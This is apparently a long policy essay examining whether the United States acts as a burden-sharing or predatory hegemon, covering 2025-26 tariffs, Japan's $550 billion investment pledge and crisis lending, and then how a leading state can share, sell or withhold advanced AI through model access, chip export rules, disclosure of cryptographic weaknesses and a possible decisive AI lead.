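Foreign sellers have so far absorbed little of the cost of American tariffs. *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study (Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026), found that the average American tariff rose from 2.6% to 13% during 2025 and that American firms and consumers bore nearly 90% of the burden. From January to August, a 10% tariff raised the price Americans paid by 9.4% and cut the price foreign sellers received by 0.6% (ITIF, 2026). Germany's Kiel Institute estimates the foreign share of the burden at only 4% (Fortune, 2026).

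Tariff revenue peaked at $31.4 billion in October 2025 (Wiseman, 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*). Americans bore 92% of the burden that month, so they paid about $28.9 billion, more than eleven times the roughly $2.5 billion that foreign sellers gave up.

These figures leave out the sales that foreign firms lost, which hurt those firms but earned the United States nothing. They may also miss changes in exchange rates, because the researchers compare goods that face different tariffs. Miran said that China paid for the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 through a weaker currency, which would make all its goods cheaper in dollars. But the dollar fell in 2025, which made imports more expensive. His argument may hold up better over time, since the foreign share rose from 6% in the early months to 14% in November, according to KSL's *NY Fed report says Americans pay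 for almost all of Trump's tariffs*. Even then, Americans were paying 86% of a tax meant to fall on other countries.

### Walt's "predatory hegemon"

The political scientist Stephen Walt thinks the administration is acting as a predatory hegemon rather than sharing a burden. *The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt 2026) defines the term as a dominant great power that treats every transaction as zero-sum and tries to come out ahead in each. All great powers drive hard bargains with rivals, but a predatory hegemon also does so with its allies.

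Suppose a hegemon can choose between two deals. In the first, it gains 5 and its partner loses 3. In the second, it gains 8 and its partner gains 12. Walt's predator takes the first deal because it gains more than its partner does. Olson's stationary bandit would take the second and look for a way to tax the partner's 12. Walt's definition is therefore narrower than exploitation in general, and a hegemon that only wants money may treat its partners better than one obsessed with being ahead of them.

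Walt contrasts this with American conduct in the Cold War, when leaders sometimes bullied allies but believed that prosperous allies made the United States safer. After the Cold War, he thinks, it became careless and wilful, though it still aimed its hostility at adversaries. His evidence that this has changed falls into several groups:

- **Tariffs for unrelated ends.** Trump put a 40% tariff on Brazil to win a pardon for its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and raised India's rate to 50% for buying Russian oil.
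- **Protection tied to trade.** The European Union accepted a one-sided agreement in July 2025, partly to keep American support for Ukraine.
- **Pledges and minerals.** Japan and South Korea promised investment in return for lower tariffs. Ukraine, Pakistan, Australia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo offered access to minerals.
- **Demands on allies' territory and politics.** Trump threatened tariffs on European states that opposed his plan to annex Greenland.
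- **Deference.** Leaders who flatter Trump get gentler treatment, and those who contradict him risk a higher tariff.

Walt predicts that the strategy will bring short-term gains and then fail. China's share of world goods exports is about 15% and the American share about 8%, so most countries can find other customers and suppliers. Threats to withdraw protection also lose their effect, because allies will stop believing Trump if he never carries them out, and he will have nothing left to threaten them with if he does. Dozens of separate agreements are hard to monitor, so partners will promise a lot and deliver little, as China did after its 2020 trade agreement with the United States. Walt expects the United States to become poorer, less secure and less influential, but he does not expect a great coalition to form against it.

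Some of his evidence is about Trump's manners and does little to show whether the United States is extracting rents. Flattery costs a foreign government almost nothing and may help it avoid paying. The trade agreements are better evidence because they can be priced.

### Japan's agreement in numbers

In July 2025 the United States agreed to charge a 15% tariff on Japanese goods, instead of 25% in general and 27.5% on cars, and Japan promised $550 billion of investment. Under a memorandum that the two governments signed that September, the American president chooses the projects. The two countries split the cash from each project equally until Japan has recovered an agreed sum, and after that the United States takes 90%. If Japan declines to fund a project, the United States may raise its tariffs again.

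Suppose a power plant costs Japan $10 billion and earns $1 billion a year for 30 years. At 5% interest, those earnings are worth $15.4 billion today. Japan's half is worth $7.7 billion, so it loses $2.3 billion, and the United States receives $7.7 billion without putting up the money. Japan would break even only if the plant earned about $1.3 billion a year.

If every project were like this one, the full $550 billion would cost Japan about $127 billion. *日美关税协议达成1年* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that the two governments had settled on projects worth only $109 billion by July 2026. At the same rate, those would cost Japan about $25 billion.

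Japan's gain from the lower tariff depends on who would have paid the higher one. Suppose Japan sells $140 billion of goods a year to the United States and the agreement lowers the tariff by ten percentage points. The table shows how many years the lower tariff would have to last to cover Japan's loss on the investments, leaving aside interest and lost sales.

| Share of the tariff that Japanese sellers would bear | Saving per year | Years to cover $25 billion | Years to cover $127 billion |
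|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $0.8 billion | 30 | about 150 |
| 14% | $2.0 billion | 13 | 65 |
| 50% | $7.0 billion | 4 | 18 |

The bottom row may be the most accurate for cars. Guancha reports that tariffs cost Toyota and five other carmakers 2.4 trillion yen, roughly $15 billion, in operating profit in the year to March 2026, though some of that loss presumably came from tariffs on cars and parts from countries such as Mexico.

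If Japan invests slowly and the 15% rate lasts, it may be better off than under the tariff Trump had threatened. But it is worse off than in January 2025, when it faced neither the new tariffs nor the pledge. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, the threat only took value from Japan, which already had access to the American market.

Miran would reply that Japan should pay for American protection, but Japan already pays part of the bill. The US Government Accountability Office found that the Defense Department committed $20.9 billion to its forces in Japan from 2016 to 2019, while Japan contributed $12.6 billion. At that rate of about $5.2 billion a year, a $127 billion charge would cover the American spending for 24 years. The spending figure excludes warships based elsewhere, nuclear deterrence and the risk of having to fight, which are probably the most valuable parts of the protection. Still,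 nobody based the $550 billion on the cost of defending Japan.

### Courts, slow payments and new partners

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's broadest tariffs did not let a president impose any tariffs. Japan had therefore paid, in part, for relief from an illegal tariff. The ruling did not cover the tariff on Japan's car exports, which rests on another law.

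American importers are owed $166 billion in tariff refunds and had received more than $115 billion by August, according to *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026). Trump then turned to a law that allowed a 10% tariff for 150 days. The trade court ruled that tariff illegal too, pending an appeal, and the tariff expired in July. *Trump's Expired Tariffs Face Suit for $31 Billion in Refunds* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that two companies sued in early December to recover the $31 billion it had raised.

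Since July the United States has charged 10 to 12.5% on many imports from 60 economies, saying that these economies fail to ban goods made with forced labour. Small importers are challenging these tariffs too. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington research group, estimates in *Section 301 & 338 Tariffs Replace Less Than 60% of Lost IEEPA Revenue* that all the tariffs since January 2025 will raise $1.9 trillion by 2036, down from the $2.7 trillion it expected before the Supreme Court's ruling. The credit rating agency Fitch puts the effective tariff rate at 7.4%, according to Business Today's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls To 7.4%* (2026). That is well below the peak but far above the rate in early 2025.

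Walt expected foreign countries to frustrate the strategy. So far, American importers and judges have done more to frustrate it, because a tariff takes money from Americans, who can sue and vote. The investment pledges take money only from foreigners, so American importers have no reason to challenge them in court.

The pledges do fit his prediction about unfulfilled promises. Japan's first projects had secured only about $2.2 billion in financing by July 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by a Chinese financial site in *美日传大消息！路透：摩根大通等银行拟助力日本5500亿美元对美投资融资* (2026). Japanese banks were reluctant because long-term dollars are expensive for them to raise. In January, Trump threatened South Korea with a higher tariff for falling behind on its promises, then withdrew the threat. By September, Japan's trade minister was reporting progress on a third round of projects (Stan, 2026, *Japan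 says progress made on $550B pact*). The slow payment may reflect resistance or the normal time it takes to build power stations.

Partners are also diversifying. Canada aims to double its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, and the European Union has reached new trade agreements with Indonesia and Mexico. The economist Richard Baldwin expects more of this. In *鞠建东×鲍德温深度对谈* (2026), a discussion broadcast by CIFER, a research centre at Tsinghua University, he describes a domino effect in which each new trade agreement puts outsiders at a disadvantage and pushes them to seek their own. The treaty of 1860 set off the same process in Europe. Butler (2026), in *Saving global economic governance from the ‘Trump shock’*, wants countries that support common rules to form a "third pole" without the United States or China.

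This helps mainly with trade in goods, where American leverage was already weakest. New customers for Canadian timber do not replace American finance or air defence. Walt's argument also explains why China got better terms than most allies. China controls refined rare earths that American industry needs, and Trump suspended his trade war with it. Canada and India had unequal success against Britain for similar reasons.

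### Burden sharing or extraction?

Some of Washington's demands are for burden sharing. In June 2025 NATO members promised to spend 5% of GDP on defence and related needs by 2035. A country that buys tanks under American pressure still has the tanks, and its neighbours are safer too. Walt is right that tariffs make such spending harder to afford, and requiring countries to buy the tanks from American firms might also extract a rent. But Europeans could well be better off paying more for their own defence than relying on a protector that may not defend them.

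Judged by the usual signs, the trade agreements look much more like extraction.

| Sign | American conduct in 2025 and 2026 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Payments compared with costs | No agreement bases the charge on the cost of protection; little of Japan's money has arrived | Extraction in design, small so far in amount |
| What the charge depends on | Rates change with threats, bargains and quarrels between leaders | Rent |
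| The penalty for refusing | Tariffs over a Brazilian trial and Indian oil purchases | Rent |
| The freedom to leave | Allies sign trade agreements elsewhere, but Trump threatens those who leave the dollar | Mixed |
| Expensive substitutes | Japan, China and South Korea have discussed a currency swap of their own | Partners fear worse terms later |

A single label for the United States would hide these differences. It still supplies security and a currency that the world uses, so it differs from a state that only collects tribute. But it is also trying to collect more than its partners agreed to pay, using a tool that takes most of the money from Americans. This policy can leave partners worse off without making the United States much richer.

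### Who would lend in the next crisis?

Kindleberger cared most about what the leading country does in a panic. The political scientist Joseph Nye called the danger that a rising China would supply too few public goods, as the United States did in the 1930s, the "Kindleberger trap". In September 2026 David Lubin, an economist at Chatham House, a London research institute, wrote of a "reverse Kindleberger trap". Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The ‘reverse Kindleberger Trap’* summarises his argument that China has the ambition but not the financial means, since the renminbi has a limited role abroad, while the United States has the means but may not want to use them beyond its own immediate interests.

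After the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the Federal Reserve lent dollars through swap lines to fourteen foreign central banks, which lent them on to their own banks. The total reached about $580 billion that December. The Fed was also protecting American markets, and most countries had no swap line. But it chose borrowers largely by how much trouble their banks could cause, and the calm that followed also helped countries without swap lines.

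The $20 billion swap line for Argentina in October 2025, by contrast, came from the Treasury, which answers to the president. Argentina was a minor trading partner, and a default there would have been unlikely to spread far. Its president, Javier Milei, admired Trump, who said shortly before Argentina's elections that the United States would not be generous if Milei lost. Walt calls the swap line a handout, but it was a loan made in a crisis, and Argentina drew about $2.5 billion and repaid it within months. Kindleberger would have approved of the speed but less of the choice of borrower, since a stabiliser has to lend where the panic is.

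One loan does not show how the United States would act in a larger crisis. The Fed has standing swap lines with five major central banks, and it would have strong reasons to use them if European or Japanese banks ran short of dollars, because those banks would otherwise sell American assets. The greater danger in Lubin's account is a crisis that begins with doubts about American debt. Frightened investors bought Treasury bonds in 2008. If investors sold them in such a crisis, more dollars would not calm them, and no other country could supply a large enough substitute.

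A government that has quarrelled with Washington can respond to this risk before a crisis by building up larger reserves or arranging a swap line with China, as Argentina did years before the American loan.

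## Which benefits of advanced AI can a leading state share, sell or withhold?

In the 2008 crisis the Federal Reserve chose which central banks could borrow dollars, but it could not stop everyone else from benefiting from the calm that followed. Kindleberger's stabiliser usually could not exclude others from the benefits it provided either. A company that sells access to an AI model, however, can serve one customer and refuse another, who then gets almost none of the benefit. Many of the strongest models are American, and in 2026 the US government ordered a company to deny access to foreigners.

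### What the supplier can take back

Developers supply AI models in two ways. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and customers use it over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers it learned in training) and run the model without the developer's help.

| Product | Can the supplier shut others out? | Can it take the product back? |
|---|---|---|
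| Published science and safety research | Only before publication | No |
| Repaired software | Hardly, once the repair goes out in ordinary updates | No |
| Open-weight models | Only before release | No, but it can stop releasing new ones |
| Access to closed models | Yes, customer by customer | Yes, within hours |
| Chips | Yes, at the point of sale | Rarely |
| Rented computing capacity | Yes | Yes |

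Published science is the closest of these to a public good. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened a system in use, and cryptographers in any country could learn from both.

A published safety method, such as one for catching a model that deceives its users, helps every developer that adopts it. The leading state also gains if accidents abroad could hurt it, so by Olson's reasoning it may pay for safety research even if nobody else does. But a safer model may also be a better product, which gives companies a reason to keep some methods to themselves.

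Chips and computing time are different because one customer's use leaves less for others. A chip in a Texan data centre is not available in Kenya, so when chips are scarce somebody has to choose who gets them. This also limits the value of open-weight models, because a poor country can download one for free and still lack the computers to run it for millions of people.

A leading state's threats are more believable when it can exclude other countries from a benefit. The hegemon in the pirate example could not credibly threaten to stop patrolling. Suppose instead that a closed model is worth 50 to the leading state and 20 to another country, which pays 5 for access. If the leader cuts that country off, it loses the payment of 5 but keeps its own 50, while the country loses a net 15. The leader can plausibly demand a higher price, up to the full 20 if the country has no alternative.

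A leading state can never completely exclude others from advanced AI. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can also run the model as if it were open.

### Who got the strongest models in 2026

Anthropic itself first restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. In April 2026 it gave the model to a group of companies and software foundations so that they could repair their products before such tools spread. The launch partners it named, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, were American, but people all over the world use their software. Anthropic was using an excludable good, access to the model, to supply something close to a public good, more secure software.

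On a Friday afternoon in June, the government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two of its newer models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Few customers had Mythos 5, but Anthropic had widely released Fable 5, a limited version, that week. The company complained that the directive did not specify the security concern. Ten days earlier, President Trump had set up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models before their release.

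Anthropic took both models offline for every customer, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way of checking nationality. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they now need such checks. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" US firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave a new model a limited release the same day.

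The June order was clearly a case of withholding. It treated British and Chinese banks alike, and neither could regain access by paying or by changing its conduct. But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in October that it had tested Mythos 5 in July.

Companies can also sell a model while withholding some of its abilities. In September OpenAI said that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A foreign customer may then get a weaker version of the model than an American customer gets under the same name.

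A leading state can withhold a model without other governments knowing it exists, so they can hardly protest. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

### Chips: a club, a subsidy and a toll

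In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a general rule for sharing chips. Eighteen allies and partners could buy advanced chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes still could not buy them. Most other countries could each buy the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice as many if their governments signed agreements with Washington on security and export controls. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not of open ones.

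This was a club whose members' main obligation was to follow American security rules. Countries in the middle group had a reason to align their policies with those of the United States, much as in Broner and colleagues' model. But the entry requirements were hard to predict. Poland was in the middle group even though it spent a larger share of its income on defence than any other NATO member.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials objected that the rule gave dozens of countries second-class status. Washington then bargained with buyers separately. The United Arab Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones it would fill with American chips at home. That November, the department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the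 Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

Separate bargains can suit both sides, and the Emirates may have wanted American data centres anyway. These bargains also let the seller charge each buyer according to how badly it needs the chips, which a published rule makes harder.

The export programme that Trump ordered in July 2025 comes closer to provision. Groups of American companies assemble packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government supports them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. American taxpayers bear part of the risk, and a country that could not otherwise afford an AI industry may get the beginnings of one. The order also aimed to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. A buyer of the whole package will depend on the United States instead, and could lose its chips, cloud services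 and models all at once. Washington could then combine its threats, as Clayton and colleagues describe, and make heavy demands later even if it supplies the package cheaply now.

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is also a club. Its name recalls Pax Britannica. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. Members promise to cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The declaration is not binding and does not guarantee any member a particular number of chips, so it is unclear what an outsider loses.

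The United States cannot keep advanced chips from a country for long without help from its partners. A Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only a Dutch company can build. Partners can ask for something in return for their help.

The best example of a rent is the US charge on chips sold to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there. Trump said he had asked for 20%. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in exchange for 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why in January 2026 he imposed the charge as a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to China.

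If an H200 sells for $30,000, the US government collects about $7,500. By the usual definition all of this is rent, because the government did not help make the chip and Nvidia would have sold it without the charge. Some of the money may come from Americans, because the charge comes out of Nvidia's profits if the company was already asking as much as Chinese buyers would pay.

The charge is hard to defend as compensation for the harm that the sale does to American security. Bargaining lowered the rate from 20% to 15%, which suggests that the rate wasn't based on an estimate of that harm, and the payment doesn't make the chip any less useful to the Chinese army. The first agreement raised little or no money because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips.

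### Repair or secrecy: the weaknesses in encryption

A state can sometimes benefit most from a discovery by keeping it secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the US government. The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

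All internet users would gain from moving to the new encryption standards. A state that kept the weaknesses secret might one day read messages that other governments and companies believe are safe. VandeHei reports that the labs have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Suppose that keeping a weakness secret for a year is worth 10 to a state that knows of it. If a rival finds the same weakness before anyone has repaired it, that state loses 40 and other countries lose 60. The state gains from secrecy if the chance of a rival finding the weakness that year is below 25%. If it also counted other countries' losses, it would choose repair at any chance above 10%. Between 10% and 25%, it keeps the secret even though the expected loss to all countries is greater than its gain, for the same reason that Big Atlantis bought too little defence.

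When two companies find the same kind of weakness within months, there is probably a fair chance that a third party will find it too. The United States did call for repair. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of its most sensitive systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, and eight technology companies publicly supported the change. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) lists British and Australian agencies among those urging a faster move.

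No hegemon can finish this repair alone, because a connection between a bank and its customer is safe only if the software at both ends uses the new method. A navy, by contrast, can clear a sea lane for ships that contribute nothing. In August more than 100 companies called for "collective action" against AI-enabled attacks of all kinds, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Most people will have to do little. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that those with automatic updates would get the protection without doing anything, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

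Early warning, by contrast, went only to a select group. Whitehouse's agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that he and others had been "briefed on something" and could not give all the details. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the European Commission said publicly that it shared the concern after the American warning, and that German authorities may shorten their deadlines. Organisations that know more can decide sooner what to repair first. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their systems by the first half of 2027, while the British timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

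The United States can also repair flaws publicly without giving up all the benefits of secrecy. The NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted messages to read later. It could do the same, and new encryption would not protect the messages it had already stored. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, relays press reports that the agency has also been using AI for months to test cryptographic standards and keeps the results secret. The United States has several procedures for choosing between secrecy and repair. In one of them, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies weigh the use of a flaw against the safety of those exposed to it. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this process is biased.

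The administration also asked the labs to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs did. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing such work. She accepts that researchers should be careful about what they disclose and give defenders time to act. But she thinks cryptography is strong because experts keep attacking it in public, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

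Goldwasser thinks a rival is likely to make the discovery whatever American labs do. The officials fear that the labs' own work makes this more likely, because a thief would not need to repeat the research. Both may be right, in which case better security at the labs would do more good than a pause. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

Open publication worked well for HAWK because hardly anyone depended on it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, since the world was still choosing replacements for the current ones. But publishing a way to break a cipher that banks already use, before it is fixed, would help thieves first.

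### China's open-weight models

A leader can charge only for what others cannot get elsewhere, and Chinese companies give away a fairly good substitute. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Alibaba and Moonshot AI have released strong models too. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the leading American closed models by some months.

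Suppose a country can earn 100 with the best American model and 60 with no advanced model. If the American model is the only one, the United States can demand up to 40 for access. If China releases a free model that lets the country earn 90, the United States can demand only up to 10. The country benefits from the Chinese release even if it keeps buying access to the American model, just as Canada benefited from having the United States next door.

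American companies use these models as well. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which he called good, fast and cheap.

Such companies face a different risk from foreign users of closed American models, because Beijing cannot switch off a model that a company like Airbnb has already downloaded. The model may still contain hidden flaws or a political slant. A company that has built its products around one family of models will also want the next version, which the developer may decide to sell or withhold. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed. The models China has released are therefore close to a public good, but nobody has promised that the releases will continue.

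China's government presents its approach as the more generous one. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Companies that are behind also have commercial reasons to give models away, since free models attract users who might not pay for a second-best one. Free models have the same effect on a third country's bargaining position whatever the motive for releasing them.

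The United States can respond by improving its own offer. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American open-weight models, partly so that they would become the standard abroad, and OpenAI released two the following month. The United States can also try to hold back Chinese models by keeping advanced chips from their developers, as in Clayton and colleagues' model of containment. Allowing H200 sales to China in return for a quarter of the sale price brings in some revenue now, but it weakens that effort and may help Chinese companies train the models that limit what the United States can charge everyone else.

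## How would a decisive AI lead change the leader's incentives?

Free Chinese models limit what the United States can charge for AI only while they are nearly as good as the best American ones. A state with a decisive AI lead would face no such competition. Its advantage in AI would give it lasting economic or military superiority over all other states together. Britain never had that much power. The United States perhaps came closest between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs, but it could not keep the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe.

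### How far ahead is the United States?

The United States leads China in AI by two measures, but neither gap is close to decisive. On the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index puts the top Chinese model only 2.7% behind the top American one.

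Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter export controls could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese labs have kept up partly by smuggling chips, using American chips in foreign data centres, and training their models on the outputs of American models. Anthropic would profit if its Chinese competitors fell behind, but Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also describes Chinese labs as short of computing power.

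The same lag matters more when progress is faster. If a measure of AI performance rises tenfold a year, a seven-month lead means a score 3.8 times as high; if it rises a hundredfold, the score is almost 15 times as high. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. A leader whose models improve themselves faster than its rivals can copy them would pull further ahead.

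Having the best models does not by itself make a country powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy gain the most from it. Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and standardised parts in one industry after another, which required many ordinary engineers. Ding has found China better at producing innovations than at spreading them. The Chinese government is trying to change this with a programme to bring AI into factories, hospitals and schools. Anthropic fears that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

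If Ding is right, a lead in AI models will take years to become a lead in wealth or weapons, and rivals can use those years to catch up. AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because it can do some of the engineering itself, though factories and power lines still take time to build.

Heavy spending doesn't prove strength either. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure. Timcke, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, interprets this as a symptom of American decline, in which investors turn to speculation because they can't find enough profitable uses for their capital elsewhere. He may be right that profits are scarce, but investors can lose money on a technology that still makes their country stronger, as many did on railways.

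### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might also gain a decisive lead without attacking anyone. Forethought's speculative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that economies have recently grown by a roughly steady percentage. An economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. But if AI and robots could do nearly all work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up.

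In the essay's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. An economy that starts at size Y, with an initial growth rate of kY, reaches size Y/(1 − kYt) after t years. The table illustrates this with two blocs that neither trade with nor copy each other. The larger starts out growing at 6% a year and the smaller at 4%.

| Years | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
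|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The larger bloc's output would become infinite before year 17, so the formula must stop holding by then. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries would be a larger bloc if they traded with one another. The United States would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest alone. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, so the calculation presumably multiplies the ratio of American output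 to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3. Britain never came near half of world output. The United States and its allies already produce more than half together, so a coalition could outgrow the others more easily than a single country could.

Imitation is the main obstacle to a decisive AI lead, since followers can copy what the leader had to discover. To stop them, the American government would have to block many of its own companies' most profitable sales. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI would probably show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell this advice, German firms might keep most of the gain, but a single AI company could take most of it.

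A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets would leak much less once AI does the research, because no human researcher would know them and no human spy could get inside. The reader concludes that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or isolated it. Such secrecy is plausible for research methods but much less so for robots and chips, which buyers can take apart.

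A decisive lead therefore looks possible but far from certain. The most likely way to get one is for a coalition to deny AI to its rivals for several years while its own AI improves quickly. A single state would find it harder because it would also have to keep its technology from its allies.

### A larger stake, and cheaper generosity

By Olson's rule, a leader that receives 25% of the world's gains from a public good will pay for it only if each dollar spent produces at least $4 in benefits worldwide. If a decisive AI lead raised its share to 75%, the threshold would fall to about $1.33. The leader would then have reason to fund work against pandemics, climate change or dangerous AI that it would previously have left to others.

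Giving would also cost it relatively less. The table is an illustration, and it ignores any effect of the gifts on prices or growth.

| Leader's share of world income | Cost of doubling everyone else's income, as a share of the leader's own | Rise in others' income if the leader gives away 1% of its own |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 300% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 100% | 1% |
| 75% | 33% | 3% |
| 90% | 11% | 9% |

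Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain gave up 1.78% of its income each year to suppress the slave trade. If a leader with 90% of world income gave away the same fraction, everyone else would be 16% richer. Even if it gave away enough to double their income, it would still be four times as rich as all of them together. It would therefore have less reason than Krasner's hegemon to fear their growth.

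A decisive lead could make public goods easier to afford without giving the leader more reason to provide them, because a larger share of world income does not guarantee a larger share of the benefits from every good. A leader that makes nearly everything at home, for example, gains little from safe sea lanes. If it receives only 5% of the benefit, it will pay only for patrols whose total benefits are at least 20 times their cost, however rich it is. It may therefore fight diseases that could reach its own people but stop doing most of what Kindleberger wanted, such as lending during a foreign financial panic that no longer threatens its banks.

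### What the leader would no longer need

Past hegemons needed other countries for many things. Britain bought foreign wheat, and the United States wanted prosperous allies against the Soviet Union. Advanced AI could end much of this need, though not at once. The best chips still depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, and in Forethought's illustration of a sudden end to trade, every country's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. Robots might eventually replace foreign suppliers and workers. Minerals would remain useful, but stronger states have seldom treated mineral-rich countries well when those countries had little else to offer.

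Other countries would have worse alternatives to dealing with the leader. Suppose a country earns 100 without advanced AI and could earn 500 with the leader's. The leader can demand up to 400. If it takes 360, the country keeps 140 and is 40% richer than before, even though the leader has taken nine tenths of the gain. But AI may also reduce what the country can earn without it, perhaps to 60 if its exporters lose their customers to automated factories. The leader could then leave the country with only 60, which is less than the 100 it earned before AI.

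A leader with no rival would have less reason to enrich its allies, who could not threaten to change sides. It would also have no arms race to tax them for. Resistance would become easier to suppress. Amodei points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Drones and automated surveillance would not refuse unless they were designed to. Moscow appears to have held back in Eastern Europe partly because unrest was expensive to put down, and a government with such tools would have less reason for caution.

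A decisive lead thus makes it easier for the leader to treat other states well, but weakens most of the outside pressures that have led hegemons to do so. The leader's behavior would depend more on what its government wanted and on who could still constrain it.

### A temporary lead and a permanent one

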